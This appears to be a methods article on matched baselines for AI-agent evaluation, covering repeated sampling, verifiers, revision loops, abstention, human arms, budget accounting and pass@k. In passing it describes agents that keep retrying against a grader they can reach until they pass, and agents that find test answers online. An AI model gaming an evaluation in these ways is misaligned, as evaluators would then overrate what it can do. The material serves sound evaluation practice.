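# Matched baselines for evaluating AI agents: separating the gains from computing, verification, refinement, abstention and human work

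## What each comparison arm is for

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a task, runs the tools the model calls, returns the results, and continues this way until the model produces an answer. Evaluators compare the agent's score with that of a simpler system, called the baseline. A matched baseline has the same tasks, information, tools, budget and scoring as the agent, and differs only in the part being tested. Many published baselines are not matched, often because the agent has several added parts and the baseline is a single call to the model.

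In an invented example, a team reports that a person working with its agent solves 70% of a set of tasks, while a single call to the underlying model solves 40%. The 30-point gain can be real, but the comparison doesn't show what caused it, because at least five things changed. The agent used far more computing than one call. Something checked its answers before they went out. It revised its drafts. It could decline to answer, and if the 70% covers only the tasks it attempted, the two percentages have different denominators. Finally, a person worked on the results and might have solved many of the tasks without the agent.

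*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses "harness" for the program around the model and treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the harness and model together. A single bare call to the model therefore lacks nearly every part of the agent, rather than just one. The comparisons here start from the raw model, meaning the underlying model with whatever tools the study gives to every arm, but without a verifier, a revision loop, an option to abstain or human help.

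A budget is the most that may be used on each task, in a stated unit such as dollars, minutes or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The realised cost is the amount actually used, which can be well below the budget. In a revision loop, the model writes a draft, then reviews and rewrites it, either for a set number of rounds or until it judges the draft good enough. Loops use up the budget quickly. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counts seven calls for three rounds of criticism and rewriting, compared with one for a plain answer.

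A verifier judges candidate answers while the agent is working. It can be a test suite, a second model or a person, and its verdict can change what the agent submits. A grader scores the final answers for the study once the work is over, and no arm may use it.

### Confounding

Suppose someone moves a sickly tomato plant from a dark corner to a sunny window and starts fertilising it the same day. A month later it has doubled in height, but we can't tell whether the fertiliser worked, because the extra sunlight could also explain the growth. When two changes happen together like this, the result can't be credited to either one, which is called confounding. To find out whether the fertiliser helped, we would need a second plant that is moved to the window but gets no fertiliser. Measuring the first plant more carefully wouldn't separate the two effects, and neither would treating a hundred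 more plants the same way.

A comparison arm is one way of doing the tasks, run under stated conditions. A contrast is the difference in outcome between two arms that are meant to differ in only one respect.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined the results of nine studies of multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model exchange messages before answering. Five of the studies compared the same systems with both a single pass and repeated sampling. The multi-agent system beat the single pass in 123 of those comparisons, but in 53 of the 123 its lead disappeared when the baseline was repeated sampling. These figures call for caution because most of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and only 15 of the 53 leads that disappeared had been large enough to distinguish from noise.

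In one of the nine, Choi and colleagues had five agents debate, across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's averages, a single run scored 67.0%, the debate 71.5%, and a simple majority vote over the five agents' answers from before the debate 74.7%. Having five answers therefore raised the score, and the debate then lowered it by 3.2 points.

### The arms and their contrasts

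The table lists eight arms, which all use the same tasks, tools and grader. Every arm after the single run also has the same budget, with verification and revision counted toward it. The next section gives the budget rules.

| Arm | What happens on each task | Contrast | Question the contrast answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | The raw model makes one attempt | None; this is the starting point | How good is the model with no help? |
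| Repeated attempts | The raw model makes several independent attempts, and a mechanical rule such as a majority vote yields one answer | Minus single run | What does extra computing buy? |
| Fixed-verifier selection | A verifier, frozen before the study, picks one of the same attempts | Minus repeated attempts | Does choosing beat counting? |
| Blind refinement | The model revises its own answer with no outside information about whether it is right | Minus repeated attempts | Is revising a better use of the budget than trying afresh? |
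| Refinement with feedback | The same loop, but the fixed verifier reports on each draft | Minus blind refinement | What is the verifier's information worth? |
| The same, with abstention | The agent may also give no answer | Minus refinement with feedback | What does the agent gain in accuracy, and lose in tasks answered, by declining? |
| Human-only | People do the tasks without the agent, under a matched budget | None; this is the human starting point | What could the people do anyway? |
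| Human extension | A person starts from the agent's output and corrects, completes or generalises it | Minus human-only; minus agent-only | What does the agent add to the person? What does the person add to the agent? |

"Agent-only" in the last row needs no new runs. It is the agent's output exactly as the person received it, graded untouched.

In the repeated-attempts arm, a majority vote is a suitable mechanical rule for a baseline because it involves no judgement about quality. But it only works when separate attempts can produce the same answer, such as a number. Mirzaei points out that it doesn't work for summaries or other prose. For open-ended tasks, the mechanical rule is to take one attempt at random, which on average scores the same as a single run, so any benefit from the extra attempts has to come from selecting among them by quality.

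The selection arm can score lower than the repeated-attempts arm. Mirzaei had a small model of 1.5 billion parameters solve school mathematics problems eight times each and then pick its best solution, which was right 71.3% of the time. Taking the most common answer from the same eight solutions gave 79.3%. Because the solutions were the same, the 8-point difference came from how the final answer was chosen.

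The right baseline for blind refinement is a fresh attempt made with the same budget. Showing that the revised answer is better than the first draft isn't enough, because a fresh attempt might also have been better. It also helps to check that the refinement loop ran. When Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method that retries only if the model judges its own answer wrong, the smallest model approved its first answer on every question, so its Reflexion arm was in fact a single run.

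The effect of feedback is similarly easy to confuse with the effect of another attempt. An agent that gets feedback from a verifier also gets to try again, and *DeFAb* (2026) notes that "a second attempt may help even when it receives no new semantic information". That paper, on repairing small scientific theories, plans to separate the two effects by giving both arms one proposal and one revision under the same limits, but showing the verifier's findings to only one arm. *MathForm* (2026), which concerns translating mathematical statements into the proof language Lean, compares a feedback loop with three independent attempts. With one model the two perform about equally, with 40.8% and 41.1% of statements translated faithfully. With another model feedback leads by 28.8% to 18.8%, but because no arm revises without feedback, we can't tell how much of that ten-point lead came from revising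 and how much from knowing what was wrong.

In the same experiment, looking up related definitions in Lean's library added 2.6 points to a single pass of the first model and 7.2 points when the feedback loop was already running. The difference between two arms therefore measures what a part adds to the setup they share, and it may change if that setup changes.

Results for an arm that can abstain have to include both coverage (the share of tasks it answers) and conditional accuracy (the share of those answers that are correct). Conditional accuracy alone can mislead because an agent can raise it by declining hard tasks, without solving any more tasks.

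In the human-only arm, people work without the agent but can still use a computer. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in designing experiments, gave its human experts the same computing and time budgets and the same AI coding model as the systems under test. It barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, because that was the skill being compared. *Iteris* (2026), an agent for research in computational mathematics, illustrates human extension. Experts audited its proofs, found a mismatch, repaired the argument with further help from the system, and reorganised long, winding derivations to make them readable. A grader who saw only the finished proof would credit the agent with the experts' work.

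### Why the verifier must not be the grader

The verifier and the grader do similar work, and in many studies the same program could serve as both. But an agent with access to the grader can keep trying until it passes. Its score then reflects its persistence and any weaknesses in the grader, and no longer estimates how well the agent would do where nobody has the answers.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives a small example of why a separate check matters. In one arm, the agents that proposed proofs also judged them, and they counted seven of ten targets as solved. A fresh verifier then reviewed the proofs, with no repairs allowed, and accepted six. One rejected proof out of seven is weak evidence about error rates, but using the agents' own verdicts as the final score would have hidden this kind of error.

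Leaks can be less obvious, as when a study lets the grader decide when revision stops or pick the best of several attempts. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark for generating research ideas, deliberately lets its scorer pick the best attempt in one comparison. An elaborate loop scored 0.245 points higher than a single run. The best of three plain runs, which together cost the same as the loop, scored 0.79 points higher than the single run. The paper treats 0.79 as an upper bound because users wouldn't have that scorer, and concludes only that the loop's gain can't be credited to its design.

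Sometimes the user does have the scorer. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared an agent with repeated single calls on 216 programming-contest problems, spending the same amount of money on each. They counted a problem as solved if the contest site's judge accepted any attempt, and repeated calls did better. The comparison is fair for settings where an automatic judge is available to identify a correct program, and the same rule applied to every arm. It doesn't show that repeated calls would still do better if the model had to choose one program to submit.

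Oracle feedback is a truthful report from the grader telling the agent whether its answer is correct. It is useful as an upper bound on what feedback could achieve, provided the results are clearly labelled as oracle results. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that self-correction without outside information has mixed results and is often harmful, while outside feedback helps in every published result it lists. However, its "external" column combines genuine verifiers with rules that use the correct answer to decide when to stop, so it can't show how much an ordinary verifier would add.

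The working rule is to withhold some test information from the agent. *DeFAb* lets its verifier comment on the public evidence but keeps the labels for the private test cases out of the feedback. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, recommends keeping hidden tests out of the agent's search until the agent commits to a final design.

### Where the set comes from

These eight arms come from separate lines of work, each addressing a different confounder, and are not an established protocol. Research on test-time computing supplied the equal-cost sampling baseline. Research on self-correction supplied the rule that a model revising its work must not have access to the right answer. Mirzaei notes that earlier work by Huang and colleagues controlled the information a method receives, while the newer study controls the budget as well. The paired human baselines come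 from experiments on collaboration, 106 of which were pooled in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). *Between Spark and Silicon* comes fairly close to a single connected series of comparisons, with four configurations running from a human-led workflow to a full agent, but it is a proposal and has no results yet.

The evidence for different rows of the table comes from different models, tasks and years. Adding the sampling gain from one paper to the feedback gain from another therefore would not reliably estimate the combined gain for a real agent.

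### Which contrasts a claim needs

Few studies need all eight arms. To test whether an agent's design makes better use of a model than simply running the model more, a study needs only to compare the agent with repeated attempts by the model at the agent's realised cost. It can omit the human arms. A longer single run is another possible control. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains models to work as organisations of agents, had one agent write as many tokens as an organisation of eight. On the benchmarks where the organisation improved results, the single agent achieved about four fifths of the gain.

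The single run can also be omitted when the claim concerns only a verifier or feedback, but keeping it takes almost no extra work because any one of the repeated attempts can serve as the single run. It should be one of those attempts so that both arms use the same temperature, the parameter that controls how random a model's output is. Single runs often use a temperature of zero, while repeated attempts need a higher one. In one of Mirzaei's six settings, that difference alone changed the score by 5.7 points.

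Testing a claim about a verifier's choices requires the selection and repeated-attempts arms, but not the refinement arm. For a claim about feedback, comparing refinement with and without feedback is enough. The abstention arm matters only if the agent can decline, but silent failures count as declining and are easy to miss.

An employer asking whether staff do better with the agent needs only extension minus human-only, and doesn't need any of the machine arms. To find out whether the staff are still needed, the employer needs extension minus agent-only. The two differences can have opposite signs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that people working with AI beat people alone by about half a standard deviation on average, across 1,955 measured effects. Only 171 of those effects came with an AI-alone arm, so most of the experiments can't show whether the people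 were still needed. In those 171, the combination did worse than the better of the two working separately, by about a third of a standard deviation.

The gain a study reports can depend heavily on which arm is used as the baseline, even when the arms are carefully designed. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) tested a team of specialised agents that checks medical hypotheses against scans, along with five single-model baselines that each change one thing. With the stronger models, the team's accuracy was 81.4%. A single model following the same step-by-step instructions reached 61.0%, so discussion among agents seems to add 20 points. But a single model that wrote one script without those instructions reached 76.3%, 5 points below the team and the best result among the simple alternatives. A hospital deciding what to install needs this second comparison, while the first is more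 useful to a researcher studying discussion. The hospital would also need to consider coverage, because the accuracy figures exclude runs that produced no valid verdict. The team completed 87.5% of its runs, while the baselines always produced some output.

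## Making tasks, information, tools and budgets match

Researchers should write down everything the arms will share before any arm runs, and only then choose a budget. Once they have seen results, they can easily find a plausible reason to drop a task or extend a limit, and these changes tend to favour the arm they hope will win.

### What to freeze before the first run

1. The task set. If there are too many tasks to run, draw some at random and keep all of them. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, drew 50 programming tasks from a public set of 200 before running any agent, and removed none afterwards.

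2. The model version. A model's name isn't enough. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that Together AI, a company that hosts open models, moved its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version of the model without changing the service's name. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other hosts, could by default serve one call at 4-bit precision and the next at 8-bit. Alternating the arms over the same days spreads any unnoticed change across all of them.

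3. The prompts. Every arm gets the same task wording, and any other difference should follow from the part under test. Conflicting instructions also do damage. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web errands, asks for a blank answer when the agent can't find the information, while the harness that Kapoor and colleagues used asked for an answer with a flag set to "false". Some models then explained why they were declining, and the grader scored the explanation as an answer.

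4. The documentation. Manuals, hints and worked examples go to every arm. Vats and Golev gave all three of their agents the same playbook of four skills.

5. The tools. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report that adding one search tool raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, by about two points. That was enough to reverse the order of two models.

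6. Internet access. In eight cases, the agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested came across the answer to a test question online, in the published dataset or in a paper. Some of them carried on without using it. Still, an arm that searches more has more chances to find an answer this way, so equal access may not be enough and the evaluators may need to block those pages.

7. The grader. It should run in the same software environment as the agent. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two harnesses gave the agent a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. The mismatch cost 13 trials, in which the agent rebuilt a component and the grader then crashed.

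8. The stopping rules. These include limits on turns, time and tokens, and a rule for rerunning technical failures. When a provider refuses requests because too many have arrived, an agent that doesn't retry can fail silently, and the failure then looks like a wrong answer.

Some harnesses make the last item hard to satisfy. Vats and Golev capped two of their agents at 40 turns, but their software couldn't set a turn limit for the third, OpenCode, so only the 15-minute time limit applied to it. A 40-turn cap would have cut short 12% to 29% of OpenCode's runs, depending on the model. Even the same cap for all three agents wouldn't have been an equal limit, because each harness defines a turn differently and may make several model calls within one.

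### One harness or several

The harness, which many papers call the scaffold, sets most of the items on this list. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of harness matters. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice between leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, while six leading models under the standard harness scored within 4.9 points of each other. *Mingbird* (2026), a study of small models on local computers, cites an experiment in which changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants.

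Two controlled studies of coding agents found much smaller differences between harnesses. Vats and Golev compared three harnesses running the same model and found gaps of at most 8 points, most of which could have been noise with only 50 tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The leaderboard scores that Zhang and colleagues cite weren't measured with matched budgets, so differences in budget may explain part of those larger gaps.

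The harness can change how many tokens an agent uses even when it hardly changes the score. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one harness and 2.6 million under another.

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs. Evaluators can fix one harness for all models, which gives a ranking that holds for that harness, or they can run every model under every harness and report how much the model and the harness each contribute. Fixing the harness is the natural choice for most comparisons between arms. Running every combination is worth the extra runs when the claim is that a component helps under any harness.

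### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard standardised

The largest attempt to put this into practice is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They found earlier results that used the same harness on four or more of these models for only two of the nine benchmarks. For the other seven, a difference between two published scores could come from the model, the harness or both.

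To work with HAL's software, an agent only has to provide one function that takes in tasks and returns answers. Everything to do with the benchmark, including grading, happens outside the agent. Each task can run in its own container or virtual machine. The software logs every model call with its settings, token counts and task, so costs don't have to be reconstructed afterwards from each agent's own records. It converts tokens into dollars using a single price list, dated 24 September 2025.

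HAL also shows that the choice of a shared harness can change which model ranks first. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 with two harnesses on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. With Browser-Use, Claude scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 32%, but with SeeAct, GPT-5 led by 42% to 37%. Runs with Browser-Use also cost more, at $1,577 against $246 for Claude and $736 against $171 for GPT-5.

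Most combinations in the study ran only once, because repeating them was too expensive, so small gaps may be noise. The models date from 2025, which also limits how far the numbers can be reused. The accounting and the checks on leaked tasks are the parts most worth copying.

### Choosing the budget unit

With the conditions fixed, the evaluators choose what to count. Every unit leaves something out, and the omission usually helps one kind of arm.

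| Unit | What it ignores | Arm it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | Everything the model reads | Verifiers, revision loops and long tool sessions, which re-read a lot |
| All tokens | That writing costs more than reading, and large models more than small ones | Arms that write much and read little, or that use an expensive model |
| Dollars | Why a price is low | Arms whose model is cheap that month |
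| Wall-clock time | How many machines are working at once | Repeated attempts, which can run side by side |
| Tool calls | Thinking between calls, and the size of each call | Arms that think at length or pack many steps into one call |
| GPU hours | Differences between chips, and all human work | Arms on newer or busier machines |
| Expert hours | Computing | Arms that replace people's work with large amounts of computing |

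Counting all tokens instead of only generated tokens can change the size of a result. Mirzaei counted generated tokens, which favours methods that re-read their own work, and then checked the results with input tokens included. When the model picked the best of its eight solutions, it had to re-read all eight, so it read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain repeated sampling. With the smallest model on school mathematics, picking the best solution trailed repeated sampling by 7.7 points at equal generated tokens and 9.1 points at equal total tokens.

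For agents that use tools, the difference is likely to be larger, because the model usually re-reads the growing task history at every turn. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) counted all tokens, including those in prompts, tool results, and the extra calls that merge several answers into one. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, a single run used about 9,200 tokens, while three runs and a vote used about 27,800.

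A count of "all tokens" can include different things in different logs. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another harness, Goose. For two of the harnesses they added up prompt, output and cached tokens, but Goose supplied only a single total. Their figures for one model work out at roughly 750 tokens per turn for Goose and 26,000 for OpenCode. 750 tokens is very low if each turn re-sends the instructions and the history, so some of the fortyfold gap may come from differences in counting, which Vats and Golev name as one likely contributor. Tokens per turn is quick to calculate and worth checking for every arm.

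Dollar costs can be used to compare arms that use different models, but prices change for reasons unrelated to the method. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. The choice of unit also affects results. When Kapoor and colleagues looked for the models with the best accuracy at each level of spending, Claude Opus 4.1, which was expensive per token, qualified on three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens but on only one when they counted dollars. A study should save the raw token counts for each model, with input, cached input and output kept separate, and date its price list so that readers can recalculate the costs at current prices.

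Cached input needs its own column because providers often charge less for text they have recently processed. An agent that re-sends a long history gets this discount many times, while separate short attempts share little more than the task description. HAL's cost figures for SWE-Agent, a software-repair harness that uses caching, count cached text at full price, so they overstate what SWE-Agent cost to run. If evaluators count the discount, all arms should start with an empty cache, or the second arm may get discounts on text cached during the first arm's run.

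Wall-clock time raises a similar problem. Ten independent attempts can run at once and finish in about the time of one, but ten rounds of revision must run in sequence. Elapsed time is the right measure for a user waiting for an answer, but a poor measure of total work. Running many tasks in parallel also distorts the timings, because machines take time to start and providers limit the rate of requests. Kapoor and colleagues don't trust their own timings for this reason and plan to time a small sample of tasks run one after another.

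GPU hours are a practical budget measure only for people who run the models on their own machines. Expert hours matter for arms that include people, and a later section converts agent costs into expert time.

When machine arms share one model, total tokens, logged by type, are a reasonable main unit for measuring budgets. When the arms use different models, dollars at a fixed price list work better. Evaluators should name the main unit in advance and also report results in at least one other unit. If the winner changes with the unit, they should say so in the headline result.

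### A worked budget

Suppose one attempt at a task uses 10,000 tokens and checking it uses another 2,500. With a budget of 100,000 tokens, the repeated-attempts arm gets ten attempts, while the fixed-verifier arm gets eight because each checked attempt uses 12,500. If a study gave both arms ten attempts, the fixed-verifier arm would use 125,000 tokens, 25% more than the repeated-attempts arm.

Having two fewer attempts lowers the chance of getting at least one right answer. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of being right, ten attempts include a right answer 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and eight do so 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). Even a perfect verifier can't choose a right answer when every attempt is wrong, so at this budget the verifier arm can't score above 83%.

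The number of checked attempts that fit in a budget also depends on the budget's unit. Suppose each attempt reads 2,000 tokens and writes 8,000, while each check reads 2,400 and writes 100. If only generated tokens count, the budget for ten unchecked attempts covers nine checked ones. The result is the same if the budget is in dollars. HAL's price list has GPT-5 at $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so an attempt costs 8.25 cents and a check 0.4 cents. If all tokens count, the budget covers only eight checked attempts, because the tokens a check reads count as much as those an attempt writes.

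### Equal caps and equal realised costs

Many agents stop early, so two arms with the same cap can use very different amounts of their budget. In *Stop or Clarify?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that checks factual claims and decides whether to look for more evidence before giving a verdict. All the methods used the same documents, search index and verifier. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, each method was allowed up to two extra searches per claim. The new agent used an average of 1.00 extra searches per claim and got 71.3% of the claims right. The best of the competing search agents used 0.28 and got 39.0% right.

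Both agents had the same cap on searches, so the new agent didn't win by having a larger allowance. But it made more than three times as many searches, so the result doesn't show that it used each one better. On FEVER, a set of claims drawn from Wikipedia, the two agents made nearly the same number of searches per claim (0.64 and 0.60), and the new agent still led by 64.0% to 41.6%. That is better evidence of how well each agent used its searches, although the agents also worded their queries differently. Raising the cap doesn't necessarily make an agent search more. With a cap of five searches on SciFact, the new agent still made exactly one per claim.

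The other approach is to compare each arm with the baseline at the arm's realised cost. This requires the sampling curve, the raw model's score at each level of spending on repeated attempts, which the next section shows how to build. The curve has points only at whole numbers of attempts, so Mirzaei draws a straight line between the two points on either side of the arm's average cost. If those points have costs c₁ and c₂ and scores s₁ and s₂, the baseline's score at cost c is:

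s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) × (c − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

To continue the example with invented scores, suppose an agent with a cap of 100,000 tokens often stops early, uses 64,000 on average and scores 65%. The baseline scores 62% with six attempts (60,000 tokens), 64% with seven (70,000) and 68% with ten (100,000). Linear interpolation between six and seven attempts gives a baseline score of 62.8% at 64,000 tokens. The agent therefore leads by 2.2 points at its average token use but trails by 3 points at the cap. The first comparison is relevant to a user who pays for every token, and the second to one who has 100,000 tokens per task and no use for the leftovers.

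An evaluator could run an interpolated baseline of 6.4 attempts per task by making six attempts on a random 60% of the tasks and seven on the rest. Kapoor and colleagues use the same idea to draw lines between whole agents. Mirzaei points out that the true curve bends above the straight line, so the method slightly understates the baseline and favours the agent. Interpolation also works only inside the measured range. If the agent uses a larger budget than the longest baseline run, the evaluators need to run more baseline attempts, since extending the line would be guesswork.

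Some studies match costs in advance. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compares a single agent with teams of agents on value-added tax cases. It measures what one team spends per case, then adjusts the single agent's cap until its average cost is within 10% of the team's on separate development cases. The plan specifies which team to use before anyone sees the main results, so nobody can choose it for its score. Costs on new cases may fall outside the 10% margin, so a study using this method still has to report what each system spent in the final test.

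Average token counts have to include failed runs. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the typical successful one, because failing agents kept going. Counting only the solved tasks would hide most of this difference. It is fairer to divide all the tokens an arm used by the number of tasks it solved. In Simhadri's HotPotQA experiment, the single run used about 24,000 tokens per correct answer, and a critique-and-retry loop used about 101,000.

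That loop used oracle feedback. Simhadri stopped the retries as soon as the answer matched the reference answer, and warns that this makes both the reported cost and the reported accuracy too favourable. The paper's budget curves need similar caution because they come from the logs of finished runs, with the questions sorted from cheapest to most expensive, an order nobody could know in advance. An agent that knew its budget might also have worked differently.

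The size of the cap also matters. A UK AI Security Institute study, discussed in a later section, found that scores can keep rising with the token budget. Comparing the arms at two or three caps shows whether the cap affects which arm wins.

### Development effort is a budget too

Suppose a team spends six weeks adjusting its agent's prompts and an afternoon writing the baseline. Even if both use the same number of tokens on the test, the measured advantage of the agent's design will include gains from the extra prompt tuning. Zhang and colleagues cite a case where an automated search for a better harness raised one model's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If only one arm gets such a search, it may gain several points from the search alone.

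HAL compared agents built for a particular benchmark with a general-purpose agent that used the same setup on every benchmark. On a set of 50 software repair tasks, the specialised agent scored higher with 11 of 12 model settings. With OpenAI's o4-mini at low reasoning effort, it scored 54% and the general agent scored 6%. The general agent is a useful product to test, but it would be a badly matched baseline for the specialised agent because nobody had adapted it to the task.

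To match tuning effort, the evaluators set aside development tasks that won't appear in the test. Each arm gets the same number of configurations to try on them, the same computing for the trials and roughly the same hours of a competent person's time. The evaluators then freeze each arm's best configuration and run the test once. Mirzaei instead fixed one configuration per method in advance, without tuning. This treats the methods equally but may show some below their best.

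Tuning on the test tasks leaks information about the answers, even if the agent never sees them, because the developer uses test scores to choose the settings. Luck alone can then produce a sizeable gain. If 20 settings would each solve half of all such tasks, and their results varied independently, the best of the 20 would score about 59% on average on a 100-task test. Settings that share a model and tasks tend to succeed and fail together, so the real inflation would usually be smaller, but the untuned baseline gets none of it.

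Borrowed code can also introduce leaks. Kapoor and colleagues ran the official example-based agent for TAU-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, and found that its worked examples included tasks from the test. They had to discard the results of runs that had cost about $1,000. The leak wasn't evident from the accuracy scores, and they found it only when they used a language model to search the agents' logs.

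### Signs of a mismatch

Most mismatches leave traces in the logs or the accounts, provided someone looks for them before comparing the scores.

| Mismatch | Sign |
|---|---|
| The provider changed the model during the study | Repeating early tasks gives different scores under the same settings |
| Instructions conflict in one arm | Many of its failures are in the format of the answer |
| One arm has an extra tool or document | Its logs contain calls or quotations that never appear in the other arm |
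| Answers are available online | The agent searches for the benchmark by name, or gives a right answer with no work behind it |
| The agent and grader use different software | Solutions work in the agent's workspace and crash in the grader |
| A limit affects only one arm | Many of its runs end exactly at the limit |
| The caps match but the spending doesn't | One arm leaves most of its allowance unused |
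| The accounts omit checking or revision | The provider's bill shows more calls than the study's cost table |
| Harnesses count tokens differently | Tokens per turn differ by a factor of ten or more |
| The accounts ignore cache discounts | The bill is lower than the calculated cost |
| Technical failures count as wrong answers | Empty answers and very short runs cluster at certain hours |
| The grader decides when to stop | Runs almost never continue past a correct answer |
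| One arm had more tuning | Its lead shrinks on new tasks, or after someone spends a week on the baseline |

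## The raw model: one run and many runs

The raw-model baseline needs both a single-run score and a sampling curve, which shows how well the model alone performs when given the agent's budget for repeated runs.

The curve needs several points, because each arm has to be compared with a baseline at the cost that arm actually incurred. The ranking of two models can also change along the curve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which compares models before and after reinforcement learning, reports scores for 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts. It reports this range because training can raise the score for one attempt while reducing the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 256.

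Evaluators need repeated runs to measure how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, because they can't calculate this from the single-run score. Suppose two models each score 50% on one attempt. The first has an even chance of solving any task on each attempt, so five attempts include a right answer on 97% of tasks. The second always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, so it stays at 50% however many attempts it gets.

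In Mirzaei's experiments, the smallest model solved 70.1% of school mathematics problems with one attempt, using about 300 tokens, and 80.9% with a vote over sixteen attempts, using about 4,750 tokens. The same vote raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 90.1% to 93.4%. An agent that was built on the smallest model and used as many tokens as the sixteen attempts would therefore have to gain almost 11 points over the model's single-attempt score to match the vote.

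### Building the curve from one pool

Running the baseline separately at every budget would be expensive. Mirzaei generated one pool of attempts per question and reused it for the whole curve:

1. Run the raw model K times on each task. Every attempt starts from the same prompt in a clean workspace, with no memory of the others. Save the full output and the token counts. K has to be large enough to cover the budget of the most expensive arm.
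2. Pick a number of attempts N, no larger than K, and draw N attempts at random from the task's pool, without replacement.
3. Apply the answer rule, such as a majority vote, to those N attempts. The rule must not use the reference answer.
4. Grade the resulting answer, and add up the cost of the same N attempts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. Average the scores and costs over the draws, then over the tasks. This gives one point on the curve.
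6. Do the same for other values of N.

Mirzaei generated a pool of 16 attempts per question and drew from it 200 times for each of eight values of N from 1 to 16. Generating new attempts for each value would have taken 52 per question. If the attempts are independent, drawing N of them from the pool is statistically the same as running the model N times.

Taking the score and cost from the same draw ensures that each point represents a run that could have happened. This matters most when the rule can stop early, because a draw that succeeds on its first attempt also has a low cost. The order of the drawn attempts also has to be random for such rules.

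More draws can't make up for a small pool. All the points on the curve share the same attempts, so a pool that happens to contain unusually good attempts raises the whole curve. When N equals K, there is only one possible set of attempts, so all 200 draws give the same result. A pool somewhat larger than the largest N makes the curve steadier at large N.

### Turning many attempts into one answer

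The shape of the curve depends on the answer rule. Suppose a model attempts a task five times. Three attempts give the right answer, and the other two give wrong answers that differ from each other. The table shows how often each rule would succeed with attempts drawn from these five.

| Attempts drawn | Last answer | Majority vote | Any attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
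| 2 | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Submitting the last of several independent answers gives the same expected accuracy however many runs there are, because no run builds on earlier ones. This baseline is still useful for checking a revision loop that returns its latest draft. If that draft is no better than a fresh attempt, the earlier rounds didn't improve the answer.

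"Majority vote" usually means that the most common answer wins, even with less than half the votes. Evaluators have to settle some details in advance. For example, *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026), a paper on a type of reasoning model, groups equivalent answers before counting, ignores unreadable ones, counts the task as failed if none is readable, and breaks ties at random. With random tie-breaking, two readable votes are on average no better than one, as in the table.

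Voting can also lower the score. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain et al., 2024) models a question with two possible answers. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote over five attempts is right 68% of the time. At 40% per attempt, the vote is right only 32% of the time, and its accuracy approaches zero as votes are added. The paper also reports that accuracy fell as the number of samples grew on questions where the most common answer was wrong. Over a whole benchmark, voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, so its accuracy tends to level off below 100%.

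### Pass@k and the perfect selector

The rule "any attempt correct" is known as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. Generate n attempts on a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. Then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. If fewer than k attempts are wrong, the second number is zero and pass@k is 1. The benchmark's score is the average pass@k over its tasks.

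With ten attempts of which two are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Calculating 1 − 0.8⁵ from the observed success rate of 20% gives only 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average. For large n the numbers of combinations become unwieldy, so software multiplies the terms (1 − k/i) for every i from n − c + 1 to n and subtracts the product from 1.

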